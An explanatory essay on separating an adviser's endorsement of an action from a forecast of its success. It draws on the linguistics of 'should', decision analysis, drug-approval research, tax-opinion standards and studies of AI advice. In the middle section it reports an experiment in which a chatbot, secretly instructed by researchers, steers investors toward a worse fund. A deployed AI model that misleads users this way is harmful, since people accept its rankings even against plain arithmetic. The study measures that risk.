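# Separating endorsement of an action from a prediction of its success in AI advice

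## Three things a recommendation can mean

A recommendation is a statement that favours one course of action. People now ask AI systems, as well as doctors, lawyers and financial advisers, what to do about an illness, a contract or a dispute with an insurer. The answer is often "I recommend this" or "you should do this", and either phrase can mean three different things.

A recommendation can mean that an action is permissible under the applicable law, rules and ethical limits. A permissible action may still be unwise or fail. A recommendation can also mean that the action is better than the other options considered, given the person's aims and the information at hand. Finally, it can mean that the action is likely to succeed, so that a stated outcome will probably occur by a stated time if the person takes it. The first two meanings are forms of endorsement, an adviser's approval of an action.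 The third is a forecast, which someone who disapproves of the action can also make.

A listener who takes an endorsement for a forecast will count on a success that nobody predicted.

### An insurance claim with three options

A probability is a number from 0 to 1, or 0% to 100%, that measures how likely something is. The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. It is roughly the average result if the same choice came up many times.

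Suppose an insurer has refused a $20,000 claim but offers $3,000 to close the matter. The claimant can accept the offer, or forfeit it and appeal. An appeal costs $1,500, win or lose, and has a 30% chance of winning the full $20,000. The claimant could also commit fraud by submitting an altered invoice, which has an 80% chance of getting the claim paid.

| Option | Permissible? | Chance of success | Expected value |
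|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | Yes | 30% (wins $20,000) | $4,500 |
| Accept the offer | Yes | 100% (pays $3,000) | $3,000 |
| Submit an altered invoice | No | 80% (pays $20,000) | Not ranked |

The appeal's expected value is 0.30 × $20,000 − $1,500 = $4,500. This is an average, since the claimant has a 30% chance of finishing $18,500 ahead and a 70% chance of finishing $1,500 behind. For a claimant who wants the highest average return, the appeal is the best option even though it will probably fail. It is worth $1,500 more on average than the offer, which is certain.

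An adviser checks whether options are permissible before ranking them, so the altered invoice is excluded even though it has the highest expected payout. An 80% chance of $20,000 has an expected value of $16,000, far more than the appeal. That figure leaves out prosecution, but the adviser does not need to estimate the fine to reject the option.

The ranking of the remaining two options depends on who is asking. If the $1,500 is next month's rent, losing it may cost far more than a dollar figure suggests, and the claimant may sensibly take the $3,000. The chance of winning is 30% for that person too. (The ranking also depends on the chance of winning staying above the break-even chance, the point at which the appeal stops being better than the offer.)

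A fourth quantity, the adviser's confidence in its own judgement, is easy to confuse with the chance of success. "I'm 95% sure you should appeal" sounds a lot like "you have a 95% chance". Changing the insurer's offer changes the adviser's confidence without changing the chance of success. If the offer is $500, an adviser could be almost certain that appealing is the better choice. If it is $4,400, the two options are nearly equal, and a small error in any of the figures would reverse the advice, so the adviser can be only slightly more than 50% sure. The appeal has a 30% chance of winning in both cases. Conversely, an adviser may have no idea which of two routes to the airport is quicker but still be sure that either will get the traveller there on time.

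### Two readings of "should"

English makes recommendations and predictions harder to tell apart because it uses "should" for both. "You should appeal" recommends something, while "the appeal should succeed" predicts something. Cariani (2013), in *Epistemic and Deontic Should*, illustrates the contrast with "There should be beer in the fridge" and "You should bet on Barcelona." Linguists call the use in the first sentence epistemic, because it concerns evidence, and the use in the second deontic, because it concerns what someone ought to do.

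Both readings involve probability, but of different things. The beer sentence is acceptable to the extent that beer in the fridge is probable given the evidence. The Barcelona sentence depends on how probable it is that you will reach your goal, presumably winning money, if you bet on Barcelona, not on how probable it is that you will place the bet. In symbols, the predictive reading tracks Pr(statement | evidence) and the advising reading tracks something like Pr(goal | action).

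Cariani tests for the difference with two short arguments. The first is that if Larry shopped today, there should be beer in the fridge; Larry certainly shopped; so there is probably beer in the fridge. This argument is fairly strong, even if it isn't strictly valid. The second is that if Larry shopped today, Mary shouldn't shop; Larry certainly shopped; so Mary probably didn't shop. This argument is plainly bad, because people often do what they shouldn't.

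Cariani offers Pr(goal | action) only as a first approximation, and the insurance example shows one reason it is incomplete. The claimant is unlikely to win an appeal, but "You should appeal" can still be true because appealing is better than the alternatives. Cariani's finished theory does rank alternatives, but it leaves open whether the ranking is based on probabilities, guarantees, or considerations that don't involve probability. A rival theory, which Cariani discusses and credits to Daniel Lassiter, ranks alternatives by expected value, as the table above does.

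The same sentence can change meaning within a minute. Dowell (2025), in *Deontic Modal Expressions*, describes looking for a colleague, Sobel, who is usually in his office on Tuesday afternoons. Before you knock, "he should be in his office" means that he is most likely there. You knock during his office hours and find the room empty. You can repeat the sentence, but it now means that his commitments to his students require him to be there, a judgement that still stands even though the prediction failed.

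A sympathetic adviser who says "the appeal should succeed" might mean that the claimant deserves to win, not that a win is likely. Kaufmann's (2026) linguistics survey, *Priority modality*, reports a relevant distinction from the philosopher Mark Schroeder. "Larry ought to buy a lottery ticket" can be advice about what Larry is to do, since buying a ticket is in his power. "Larry ought to win the lottery" is most naturally a remark about how things would ideally go, since Larry can't bring about a win and nobody could blame him for losing.

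On the standard account, which Kaufmann traces to the linguist Angelika Kratzer, "should" has one general meaning, and the context supplies a set of possible situations that fit the relevant facts and a standard for ranking them. The standard may be a body of law, somebody's goals, somebody's desires, or what normally happens. "Should" then means roughly that something is true in all the top-ranked situations. Ranking them by the claimant's goals makes the sentence advice, while ranking them by what normally happens makes it a prediction. Speakers can state the standard ("in view of what you want", "according to state law"), but they usually leave it out, so the listener has to guess which one they mean.

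Even when a listener correctly hears "should" as a prediction, the word does not specify a probability. Cariani adapts an example from Seth Yalcin, a philosopher of language, about a raffle with 1,000 tickets, of which Bloggs holds 420. "Bloggs should win the raffle" can be read as true if 580 other people hold one ticket each, but not if one other person holds all 580, even though Bloggs's chance is 42% in both cases. The predictive "should" can therefore mean that an outcome is more likely than any single rival, even if its chance is below one half.

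The readings also follow different logic, which matters for any plan with several steps. *Putting oughts together* (Boylan 2023) gives the example of an office building where 26 people work and each takes a sick day about once a month. Alice should be in today, Bob should be in today, and so on down to Zadie, but it does not follow that everyone should be in today. With 21 working days in a month and independent absences, each worker is present about 95% of the time, but all 26 are present on only about 28% of days. Duties, unlike expectations, do add up. If I ought to help Alice and I ought to help Billy, it is hard to deny that I ought to help both, and Boylan defends this principle against several apparent counterexamples. If the appeal needs four independent things to go right, each with a 74% chance, an adviser could fairly say of every step that it should go well, even though the appeal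 as a whole would have a 30% chance.

### "May", "should" and "must"

The three common words for advice differ in strength. Kaufmann notes that words of possibility, such as "may" and "can", do not pick out one course of events as better than another. "You may appeal" means that the rules allow both appealing and not appealing. "Should" and "ought" do pick one out, but weakly. One can say that Mary ought to get her cat vaccinated but doesn't have to, whereas it sounds wrong to say that she has to but it isn't the case that she ought to. *Deontic Conditionals* (Silk, 2015) quotes the philosopher Paul McNamara, for whom to say "ought" is "merely to provide a nudge", while to say "must" is typically to command or require.

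Each word also has a predictive use, and these uses form their own scale. According to *A square of necessities*, a speaker who says that John ought to be in his office is inclined to believe that he is there. "Must" expresses a stronger inclination, and "may" expresses none.

| Word | Applied to the action | Applied to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| may | "You may appeal": the rules allow it | "The appeal may succeed": success is possible |
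| should | "You should appeal": it is the best option | "The appeal should succeed": success is the expected result |
| must | "You must appeal by Friday": the rules require it | "The appeal must have succeeded": the speaker infers that it has |

If "should" always implies "may", anyone who hears a recommendation can assume the action is permissible. Boylan treats this implication as generally accepted. Silk disagrees, at least for conditional sentences, where "if this is so, you should do that" can be fine while the same sentence with "may" sounds odd. I doubt that this disagreement affects much practical advice. Whatever "should" implies, an adviser's use of the word is not evidence that it checked the law. An adviser that ranked the three insurance options by money alone would say "you should" about the altered invoice.

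### The miners

The insurance appeal will probably turn out worse than the offer. In a well-known philosophical case, the right choice is certain to turn out worse than some alternative, and everyone knows this beforehand. Derek Parfit made the case known and credited it to Donald Regan. Most people now cite the version in Kolodny and MacFarlane's *Ifs and Oughts* (2010).

Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and nobody knows which. Floodwater is coming. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block one, all the water goes into the other and kills anyone inside. If they block neither, each shaft half fills, and the one miner lowest down drowns.

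| Action | If the miners are in A | If the miners are in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 saved | 0 saved |
| Block shaft B | 0 saved | 10 saved |
| Block neither | 9 saved | 9 saved |

Kolodny and MacFarlane take it as obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft, and think most reasonable moral views will agree. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five on average, while blocking neither saves nine for certain. Yet blocking neither is not the best action in light of all the facts, because blocking the shaft the miners are in would save all ten. The rescuers can be entirely sure of their judgement and equally sure in forecasting that it will not produce the best result.

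The miners case also shows that the "best available" action isn't always the one most likely to be best in light of all the facts. G. E. Moore held that we may be justified in saying we ought to do something if it is probably best in that sense. Blocking neither shaft has no chance of being best in that sense, while blocking either one has a 50% chance, so Moore's rule favors blocking one of the shafts, which risks ten lives. Kolodny and MacFarlane add the everyday case of a driver approaching a blind intersection on a country road. Very probably no car is coming, so speeding through is very probably best in light of all the facts. The driver still shouldn't do it, because the unlikely result would be so bad. If the hazard were a mud puddle instead of a collision, with the same odds, the answer would change.

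Moore's rule again leads to the wrong recommendation in the insurer case, which is to accept the $3,000 offer. Seven times in ten, a claimant who appeals will wish they had accepted, so the offer is the option most likely to turn out best, but it pays $1,500 less on average than appealing.

Which action is "best available" depends on the information used to judge it, so in advice it matters whose information that is. Kolodny and MacFarlane imagine an adviser who knows that the miners are in A. The rescuer says that they ought to leave both shafts open, and the adviser replies, "No, you ought to block shaft A." The reply is natural and expresses a real disagreement, although the rescuer reasoned well from what they knew. In Dowell's racetrack version, a gambler concludes from past form that Blue Blazer is the horse to back, but a bystander who knows that someone has drugged Blue Blazer says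 to back Exploder. The gambler would have been open to criticism for betting any other way on the information they had, yet the bystander's advice is still the advice to take. An adviser that has not read the insurance policy is in the gambler's position. It may reason faultlessly in recommending an appeal and still be wrong in the judgment of anyone who has seen the exclusion on page 12.

Philosophers disagree about what the miners case shows about language. We accept that if the miners are in A we ought to block A, and that if they are in B we ought to block B. They are in one or the other, so it seems to follow that we ought to block one of the shafts. That contradicts our original verdict that we ought to block neither. Kolodny and MacFarlane respond by giving up modus ponens (the rule that takes you from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q") for sentences of this kind. Silk thinks that is premature,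 because the puzzle appears with "should" and disappears with "must" or "may". Dowell points out that some uses of "ought" concern the facts, whatever anyone knows. Dowell's point is the one that matters in practice. After a lost appeal, "you should have taken the offer" is true in light of all the facts but false as a criticism of the advice.

Silk's discussion also includes a close parallel to the claimant with no money for the rent, in which a rescue team has never lost anyone and is determined to keep it that way. Only the aim has changed, not the shafts or the probabilities, but "if they're in A, we must block A" begins to sound right, and "we should block neither" no longer seems true.

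### Good decisions and good outcomes

The miners example illustrates a standard distinction in decision analysis, the applied study of how to choose under uncertainty. Ron Howard, a founder of the field, separates a good decision from a good outcome. Training magazine's *The Art and Science of Making a Good Decision* quotes definitions in which a good decision is a logical one, based on the decision-maker's uncertainties, values and preferences, and a good outcome is one that is "profitable or otherwise highly valued".

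Good and bad decisions can each turn out well or badly. A claimant who appeals has made the same decision whether they win or lose. A claimant who submits the altered invoice has made a bad decision, whether they collect $20,000 or end up in court. People still tend to judge decisions by their outcomes, a habit that psychologists call outcome bias and poker players call "resulting".

An action can be the right choice even if it will probably fail. Suppose a poker pot holds $100, staying in costs $20, and the player has a 25% chance of taking the pot. Staying in gains $100 a quarter of the time and loses $20 the rest, for an average gain of $10, so the player should stay in despite losing three hands out of four. This distinction is easy to lose sight of. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that draws on the experience of transport officials,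 explains well how decisions differ from results, but then illustrates the difference with a poker example that describes the correct decision as the one with the highest probability of winning, "even if that is only 51%".

A single outcome cannot show whether the advice was good, or whether the forecast was. If an adviser gives an appeal a 30% chance and it loses, that tells us little, because a loss was likely whether the true chance was 30% or 10%. Judging an adviser's forecasts takes many cases. An adviser is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the frequencies, so that about 30% of the appeals it puts at 30% win. But calibration measures only the forecasts. An adviser could be right about the odds of every appeal, offer and altered invoice and still give bad advice, such as recommending the altered invoice.

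## Evidence that people hear advice as a guarantee

The best evidence that people confuse permission, recommendation and prediction comes from medicine, where patients encounter the three separately. An agency approves a drug, a doctor recommends it, and someone may tell the patient how likely it is to work. Research on AI advice is newer, and most of it measures whether people follow or believe the advice, not whether they expect it to work.

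### Permission heard as effectiveness

A company can't sell a new prescription drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The agency first reviews trial results to confirm that the drug's benefits outweigh its harms, so approval is both permission to sell the drug and fairly good evidence that it does some good. But it is a mistake to conclude from approval that the drug does a lot of good or works better than the alternatives.

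The FDA can approve a drug even if its benefit is small. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) describes Rozerem, a sleeping pill that the FDA approved although the leader of its review team judged the effect to be "of marginal clinical significance" and added that patients did not seem to notice any benefit. The agency also approved a higher dose of the dementia drug Aricept against the advice of its own medical and statistical reviewers. Only 13% of the magazine advertisements that Schwartz and Woloshin analysed gave any data on benefit. Federal rules require advertisements to include a true statement about "effectiveness", but the FDA takes that word to mean what the drug is for.

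Two years earlier, the same two physicians had published a randomized trial on how the public interprets FDA approval of drugs. Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* summarizes the results. Of 2,944 US adults, 39% believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% believed that it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

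The trial also tested a remedy. Participants chose between two cholesterol drugs. One was approved because it lowers cholesterol, a surrogate outcome (a measurement that stands in for what patients care about), and the other because it reduces heart attacks. They also chose between a newly approved heartburn drug and one approved eight years earlier. Some participants chose without an explanation. Others first read a short explanation, for example that it takes time to establish whether new drugs are safe. A directive group read the same explanation plus an instruction, for example to ask for a drug with a longer track record.

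| What participants read | Chose the drug shown to reduce heart attacks | Chose the older heartburn drug |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 59% | 34% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 53% |
| Explanation and instruction | 71% | 53% |

The instruction added nothing. A sentence about what approval does not settle was alone enough to change the choices of 12% of participants in one case and 19% in the other.

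Some of the effect remained even when the doctor's advice conflicted with it. *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (Medical Xpress, 2011) reports that researchers asked participants what they would do if their doctor recommended the drug that only lowers cholesterol. Without an explanation, 49% said they would ask for the drug shown to prevent heart attacks, compared with 58% after the explanation and 61% after the explanation and instruction. These choices were hypothetical, and contradicting a real doctor is harder.

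An official label can inflate expectations further. Since 2012, the FDA has been able to designate a drug a "breakthrough therapy" if preliminary evidence suggests it may be substantially better than existing treatments. Schwartz and Woloshin, with Tamar Krishnamurti and Baruch Fischhoff of Carnegie Mellon University, tested how the word "breakthrough" affects readers. AJMC's *Dissecting the Patient Perception of FDA's Breakthrough Designation* reports that 597 US adults, recruited online, each read one of five descriptions of a lung cancer drug that the FDA had approved because it shrank tumors.

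Medical Xpress' *Word 'breakthrough' dramatically affects perceptions of a new drug's effectiveness* (2015) reports that 11% of people who read only the facts about a drug rated it "very" or "completely" effective. Adding "breakthrough" raised this to 23%, and adding "promising" raised it to 25%. Of those who read "breakthrough", 31% wrongly believed that the drug had been proven to save lives. This share fell to 16% among people who also read that the drug's approval "may be contingent" on later evidence, and to 10% among those who read that it "is contingent".

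Doctors make some of the same mistakes. *Physicians' Knowledge About FDA Approval Standards* (Kesselheim, Woloshin and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 692 US internists and specialists. It found that 73% thought approval typically means a drug is as effective as others approved for the same condition, though a drug may only have to beat a placebo. When offered two new drugs that both met the legal definition of a breakthrough, 94% picked the one labeled a breakthrough. I would not rely on the 94%, because the researchers described only the other drug as not yet shown to improve survival or symptoms.

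A randomized part of the survey gives cleaner evidence. Each physician read one of four versions of a mock press release about another lung cancer drug. Adding the word "breakthrough" by itself made no visible difference. After reading the facts alone, 64% of physicians agreed that the drug improves survival, compared with 63% when the release also used the word. A warning that the effect on survival was unknown lowered agreement, but 50% of the physicians who read it still said the drug improves survival.

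Pharmacists did somewhat better on the question about comparative effectiveness. *Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards* (Herink, Johnston and colleagues, 2022) found that 42% of the 212 US pharmacists who answered it got it wrong, although only 9.6% of those invited took part in the survey. About 63% were fairly or very certain that a "breakthrough" drug is a major advance over existing treatments.

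Patients vary more than these percentages suggest. Forrest, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 US women with breast cancer for *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*. Many understood approval to mean that benefits outweigh risks. Others took it to mean that a drug "helps most people" or is better than the standard treatment, and one expected fewer side effects than from drugs already on the market. But some expected less. One woman with metastatic disease said that "the only surefire thing is that I will never get cured."

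This evidence bears on AI advice by analogy. FDA approval requires evidence that a drug works, so people who expect great things from an approved drug are exaggerating a real benefit. An AI system that answers "yes, you can appeal" gives less reason to expect success, because a right to appeal doesn't indicate whether appeals work.

### Recommendation heard as likely success

Doctors will recommend a treatment that they do not expect to work. In the press-release experiment, Kesselheim and colleagues also asked physicians whether they would suggest the drug to patients with late-stage lung cancer. About 93% of those who read the facts alone said yes, as did 89% of those who read the warning, although only half of the warning group believed that the drug prolongs life. This is reasonable, because a patient with late-stage cancer may have no better option. A patient who hears "I suggest you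 try this" as "this will probably help you live longer" attributes to the doctor a belief that many of these doctors did not hold.

Patients respond to how confident their doctor seems. One of the women interviewed by Forrest and colleagues said of her doctor, "If you are confident, then I will be confident." But the doctor may be confident that the treatment is the right choice, not that it will work.

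Chemotherapy for advanced cancer is the best-documented case. Once lung or bowel cancer has spread to distant organs, chemotherapy can lengthen life and relieve symptoms, but it very rarely cures. Weeks and colleagues (2012), in *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer*, surveyed 1,193 US patients who had received it for one of these cancers. They found that 69% of patients with lung cancer and 81% of those with bowel cancer did not report understanding that the treatment was not at all likely to cure them.

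The rate depends a great deal on the question. Temel and colleagues (2011), in *Longitudinal Perceptions of Prognosis and Goals of Therapy*, questioned about 150 patients with newly diagnosed metastatic lung cancer. Only about a third said their cancer was curable, yet 69% said one goal of their treatment was to get rid of all the cancer. Some patients evidently believed both that their cancer was incurable and that treatment was meant to eliminate it, or took "goal" to mean something to hope for.

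At least three explanations are possible. Patients may have heard the truth and refused to accept it. They may know the odds and still answer hopefully, in which case the answer expresses an attitude rather than a forecast. Or their doctors may never have told them plainly. *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices* gives some support to the third explanation. Fewer than half of the physicians surveyed said they tell patients when a drug's approval rests on a surrogate measure, and at least a third did not consider the fact relevant.

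Poor communication can't fully explain these mistaken beliefs, though. Weeks and colleagues found them to be more common among patients who rated communication with their doctor very favorably. Patients may like doctors who encourage them, or hopeful people may give kinder ratings to everyone, but we can't distinguish between these explanations using the survey.

It also cannot show that the recommendation caused the belief, because that would require comparing patients whose doctors recommended chemotherapy with similar patients whose doctors merely offered it. The patients may also have misunderstood what the chemotherapy was meant to achieve as much as how likely it was to work. An oncologist who recommends chemotherapy to extend a patient's life by some months may be right that it will probably do so, while the patient is thinking of a cure. An AI adviser that gives "a 70% chance of success"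 without saying what counts as success could cause the same misunderstanding.

### Probability heard as a fixed outcome

People can miss uncertainty even when it is stated. Savelli and Joslyn (2013), in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users*, gave people weather forecasts with an 80% predictive interval, a range that should contain the actual temperature 80% of the time. When a diagram showed the range for the daytime high as a bracket with a number at each end, some participants read the upper number as the daytime high and the lower number as the overnight low. Joslyn and Savelli call this a deterministic construal error, in which the reader mistakes an expression of uncertainty for a statement about a fixed amount. People make a similar error with hurricane maps when they read the cone of possible storm tracks as the size of the storm.

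A customer could easily make this mistake with a repair estimate. If an adviser says the repair will cost "$2,000 to $5,000", the customer may assume that a basic job costs $2,000 and a full job costs $5,000, when the adviser meant that there is only one job and its cost isn't known yet.

These experiments don't show that people round a 70% chance up to certainty. In other experiments from the same research group, people deciding whether to salt roads against ice made better decisions when given a probability of freezing than when given a single predicted temperature. The error seems to arise when the numbers would also fit a more familiar, definite quantity that readers have in mind, such as the daily high and low they see in weather forecasts every morning.

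### Advice from AI systems

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether people hear an AI system's advice as a guarantee. A simple test would have a system recommend an action, ask people how likely it is to succeed, and compare their answers with the chance the system would have given or with what happened. The closest study in subject may be *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure? (2025)*, which interviewed 14 people who used ChatGPT to plan long-term goals such as starting a career. The interviewers introduced two kinds of uncertainty, about what a person wants to achieve and about which steps to take, but someone could settle both and still have a plan that will probably fail. Fourteen interviews are also too few to establish how common the misreading is.

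The experiments that do exist measure belief in an AI system's answers, or whether people do what it recommends.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers to factual questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability that the model had assigned to its answer. People thought the answers were more reliable than the internal confidence warranted. Longer explanations raised people's confidence further without making the answers more accurate. The gap between people's estimates and the model's internal confidence shrank when the researchers reworded the explanations to express that internal confidence.

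This directly measures the gap between the confidence an AI system has in its answers and the confidence users take from them. But it only covers whether an answer is true, and a user could be perfectly calibrated about that and still misjudge the chance that a recommended action will work.

Advice can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone received the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers picked details that the AI model almost always got wrong, so that following its advice could not count as sensible reliance on a good source. In the experiments with money at stake, participants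 gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: pre-generated wrong answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: confidence also measured | 17% | 1% |
| 2: with money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no confidence question | 32% | 2% |
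| 3: with money at stake, reminder each time | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice appears automatically | 35% | 1% |
| 4: with money at stake | 39% | 7% |

Accuracy also fell, from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it across the conditions without money at stake. Since the group with AI also answered more questions, the advice must have led some people away from correct answers. This is unusual, as Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way toward another person's advice.

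Confidence showed the opposite pattern. In the second experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without money at stake, the average was 29.6 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it. Part of the difference may arise because people who wrote "I don't know" also rated their confidence, presumably low. But those answers made up only 17% of the responses without AI. Even if all of them had been rated zero, leaving them out would raise the average only to about 36.

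When errors cost them money, people asked for the AI's advice slightly less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in the second experiment) and got more answers right. They still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. No one has tested whether the effect would be as large with an AI system that is usually right, or how stakes larger than 10 cents would change it.

Extending the result to recommendations is an inference. If a fluent answer makes people feel that a factual question is settled, "you should appeal" might make them feel that the outcome of the appeal is settled too. But people may be less certain about an appeal that hasn't been decided than about a question about a turtle, which has an answer somebody could look up.

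Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested an actual recommendation. Participants received play money, convertible to real money, and first decided how much of 100 units to invest in each of six rounds. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index and differed only in fees. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% at the end, and the other charged 6 units per purchase and 3% at the end. For someone investing 45 units a round, the first fund is better, because (45 − 2) × 0.91 ≈ 39.1 while (45 − 6) × 0.97 ≈ 37.8. For someone investing 100, the second is better (about 91.2 against 89.2). Market growth multiplies both figures equally, so neither the market's performance nor the investor's attitude to risk changes which fund is better.

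Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better of two funds. Other investors chatted with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to promote one of the funds. Of these investors, 87% chose the better fund when the chatbot promoted it, and 34% did when it promoted the worse one. In a separate check with a neutral instruction, the model identified the better fund in 99% of 1,000 cases.

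Warning some investors that the chatbot came from their "bank", played by another participant whose bonus depended on the investors' choice, did not make them less likely to follow its advice. Human advisers working for a commission had less influence. 80% of their clients chose the better fund when the advisers promoted it, and 49% still chose it when the advisers promoted the worse one.

These investors correctly understood the chatbot to be saying that one fund was the better choice. That claim was false, but they did not mistake an endorsement for a forecast. The study is strong evidence that people accept an AI system's claim about the best available option, even when arithmetic would refute it. Greubel and colleagues also asked investors how confident they were that they had picked the better fund, but an investor can be confident in that ranking and still expect the market to fall.

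Outside the laboratory, many people act on what chatbots advise. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of 2,302 UK residents by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, while a control group chatted with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed personal matters said they had followed its advice. In the hobby group, 59.5% said the same, which suggests that much of the 75.6% reflects advice that was easy to follow or a readiness to say yes to researchers.

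More than 60% reported following advice even when automated graders rated it as high-stakes, based on how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was. Luettgau and colleagues read this as a sign that people fail to adjust their reliance to the stakes. They may be right, but people can follow high-stakes advice without misunderstanding it. A claimant who appeals with $20,000 at stake, knowing the chance of success is 30%, is following good advice.

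The trial also measured how the advice turned out, which few studies do. At follow-up, people who had discussed a personal problem had no better well-being than those who had talked about hobbies. The two groups also gave similar answers when asked whether the advice they followed had made them feel better. The trial did not record what participants had expected from the advice, so they may have counted on it to help or only thought it worth trying.

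People also don't follow chatbots regardless of what they say. *Tailored to you (2026)*, a study of personalized AI models, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice when the AI system justified it badly. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations (2026)*, most of the 572 participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity, after talking with ChatGPT, with one of the remaining participants or with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed what they did with the money. That might be because the question was about their own generosity, which an adviser has no special knowledge of. By contrast, most people who ask about an insurance appeal have never filed one.

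## Saying that an action is permissible without endorsing it

Before telling someone that an action is permissible, an adviser has to find the rule that permits it, which may be a law, a contract, a professional standard or the adviser's own policy. The adviser then states the rule's scope and conditions, such as a deadline, and the questions that the permission leaves open.

An adviser might tell the claimant with the refused $20,000 claim, "Your policy lets you appeal within 60 days of the refusal, unless you accept the insurer's offer first. I can't tell from the policy whether an appeal would win or be worth the $1,500." Answering only "yes, you can appeal" leaves out the deadline and the effect of accepting the offer, and a hopeful claimant can easily take it as encouragement. An adviser that hasn't seen the policy can't say whether it allows an appeal, but can tell the claimant what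 to look for.

### Tax positions that will probably lose

US tax practice separates permission from prediction in unusual detail. A tax position is a view of how the law treats an item on a return, for example that the taxpayer may deduct a certain expense. Because the law is often unclear, taxpayers are allowed to file a return based on a position that would more likely than not lose if the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) challenged it.

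The permission is protection from a penalty. According to eCFR's *Substantial understatement of income tax*, the government's online text of the regulation, a taxpayer who substantially understates their income tax owes a penalty of 20% of the shortfall. For an individual, an understatement is substantial if it exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the correct tax. Outside tax shelters, the penalty does not apply to an item backed by "substantial authority", meaning that the statutes, rulings and court decisions in its favor carry substantial weight compared with those against it.

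Suppose a taxpayer claims a deduction that lowers their tax from $60,000 to $50,000, and a court later rejects it. They owe the unpaid $10,000 with interest regardless. If they had substantial authority for the deduction, the penalty does not apply. If they lacked that authority and did not disclose the position on the return, the penalty would normally be $2,000.

A tax position can have substantial authority with a 50% or lower chance of winning, because the regulation places that standard below "more likely than not" (a greater than 50% chance) and above "reasonable basis". Rothman (2011) explains in *Tax Opinion Practice* that a taxpayer with only a reasonable basis can still avoid the penalty by disclosing the position to the IRS.

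The meaning of "reasonable basis" has changed. Under an earlier edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, a position could have a reasonable basis even if it was "arguable but fairly unlikely to prevail in court". Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a "merely arguable" position no longer qualified. An adviser that learned the old rule would now call too many positions permissible, so advice that an action is permissible should include the date of the rule it relies on.

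Substantial authority can exist for more than one position on the same item. One business might deduct a cost all at once while another, in identical circumstances, spreads it over five years. Both returns could be permissible even though a court would accept only one treatment. Calling a treatment permissible is therefore not a prediction that it would win in court, nor does it rank one treatment above the other.

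The regulation also excludes the odds of an audit. Suppose the IRS has a 5% chance of challenging a position, and the position has a 40% chance of winning if challenged. The taxpayer's chance of keeping the money is 95% + (5% × 40%) = 97%, but only the 40% counts towards the standard. According to Rothman, the American Bar Association complained in 1985 that lawyers were using weak claims to exploit "the lottery of the tax return audit selection process". An adviser who tells a taxpayer that a deduction "will probably work" could mean either that it would probably survive a challenge or that the taxpayer will probably keep the money.

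An adviser's opinion does not make an action permissible. Under the regulation, neither a tax professional's conclusion nor the taxpayer's own belief counts as authority, although the cases and rulings the professional relies on may. According to Rothman, the IRS or a court decides independently whether substantial authority existed, so an adviser's letter to that effect can only reassure the client and perhaps help to show good faith. A chatbot's statement that an action is allowed gives no more protection than such a letter.

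Under the current rules described in The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions*, a tax preparer generally needs substantial authority for a position, or a reasonable basis if the return discloses it. Tax shelter positions must be more likely than not to succeed. A preparer who breaks these rules can owe a penalty of $1,000 or half the income they earned from preparing the return, whichever is greater. Preparers must also tell clients which penalties are reasonably likely to apply and whether disclosure would avoid them. An accountant's willingness to sign a return is therefore evidence that they think the position is permissible, but it may not be evidence of anything else.

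### From "reasonable basis" to "will"

Tax lawyers use a ranked set of terms based on these standards. Rothman guesses the average percentage that experienced tax lawyers would assign to each term if forced to. *Why Tax Opinions Are Valuable*, from the law firm Wood LLP, gives its own percentages.

| Term | Where it comes from | Rothman | Wood LLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will | Custom | 90–95% or more | Nearly assured |
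| Should | Custom | 70–75% | About 60% |
| More likely than not | Regulation, which sets the figure at over 50% | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Substantial authority | Law and regulation, with no figure | 35–40% | About 40% |
| Realistic possibility of success | Professional standards; former regulations set the figure at about one in three | 33⅓% | Not listed |
| Reasonable basis | Law and regulation, with no figure | 20–30% | About one in three |
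| Not frivolous | Court and professional rules, with no figure | "?" | 10–20% |

Only "more likely than not" has an official number today. The numbers for the other terms are set by custom and vary. In another article, Wood LLP puts "reasonable basis" at 20% or 25% instead of one in three. Two lawyers might also differ by ten percentage points on the probability that a "should" opinion implies.

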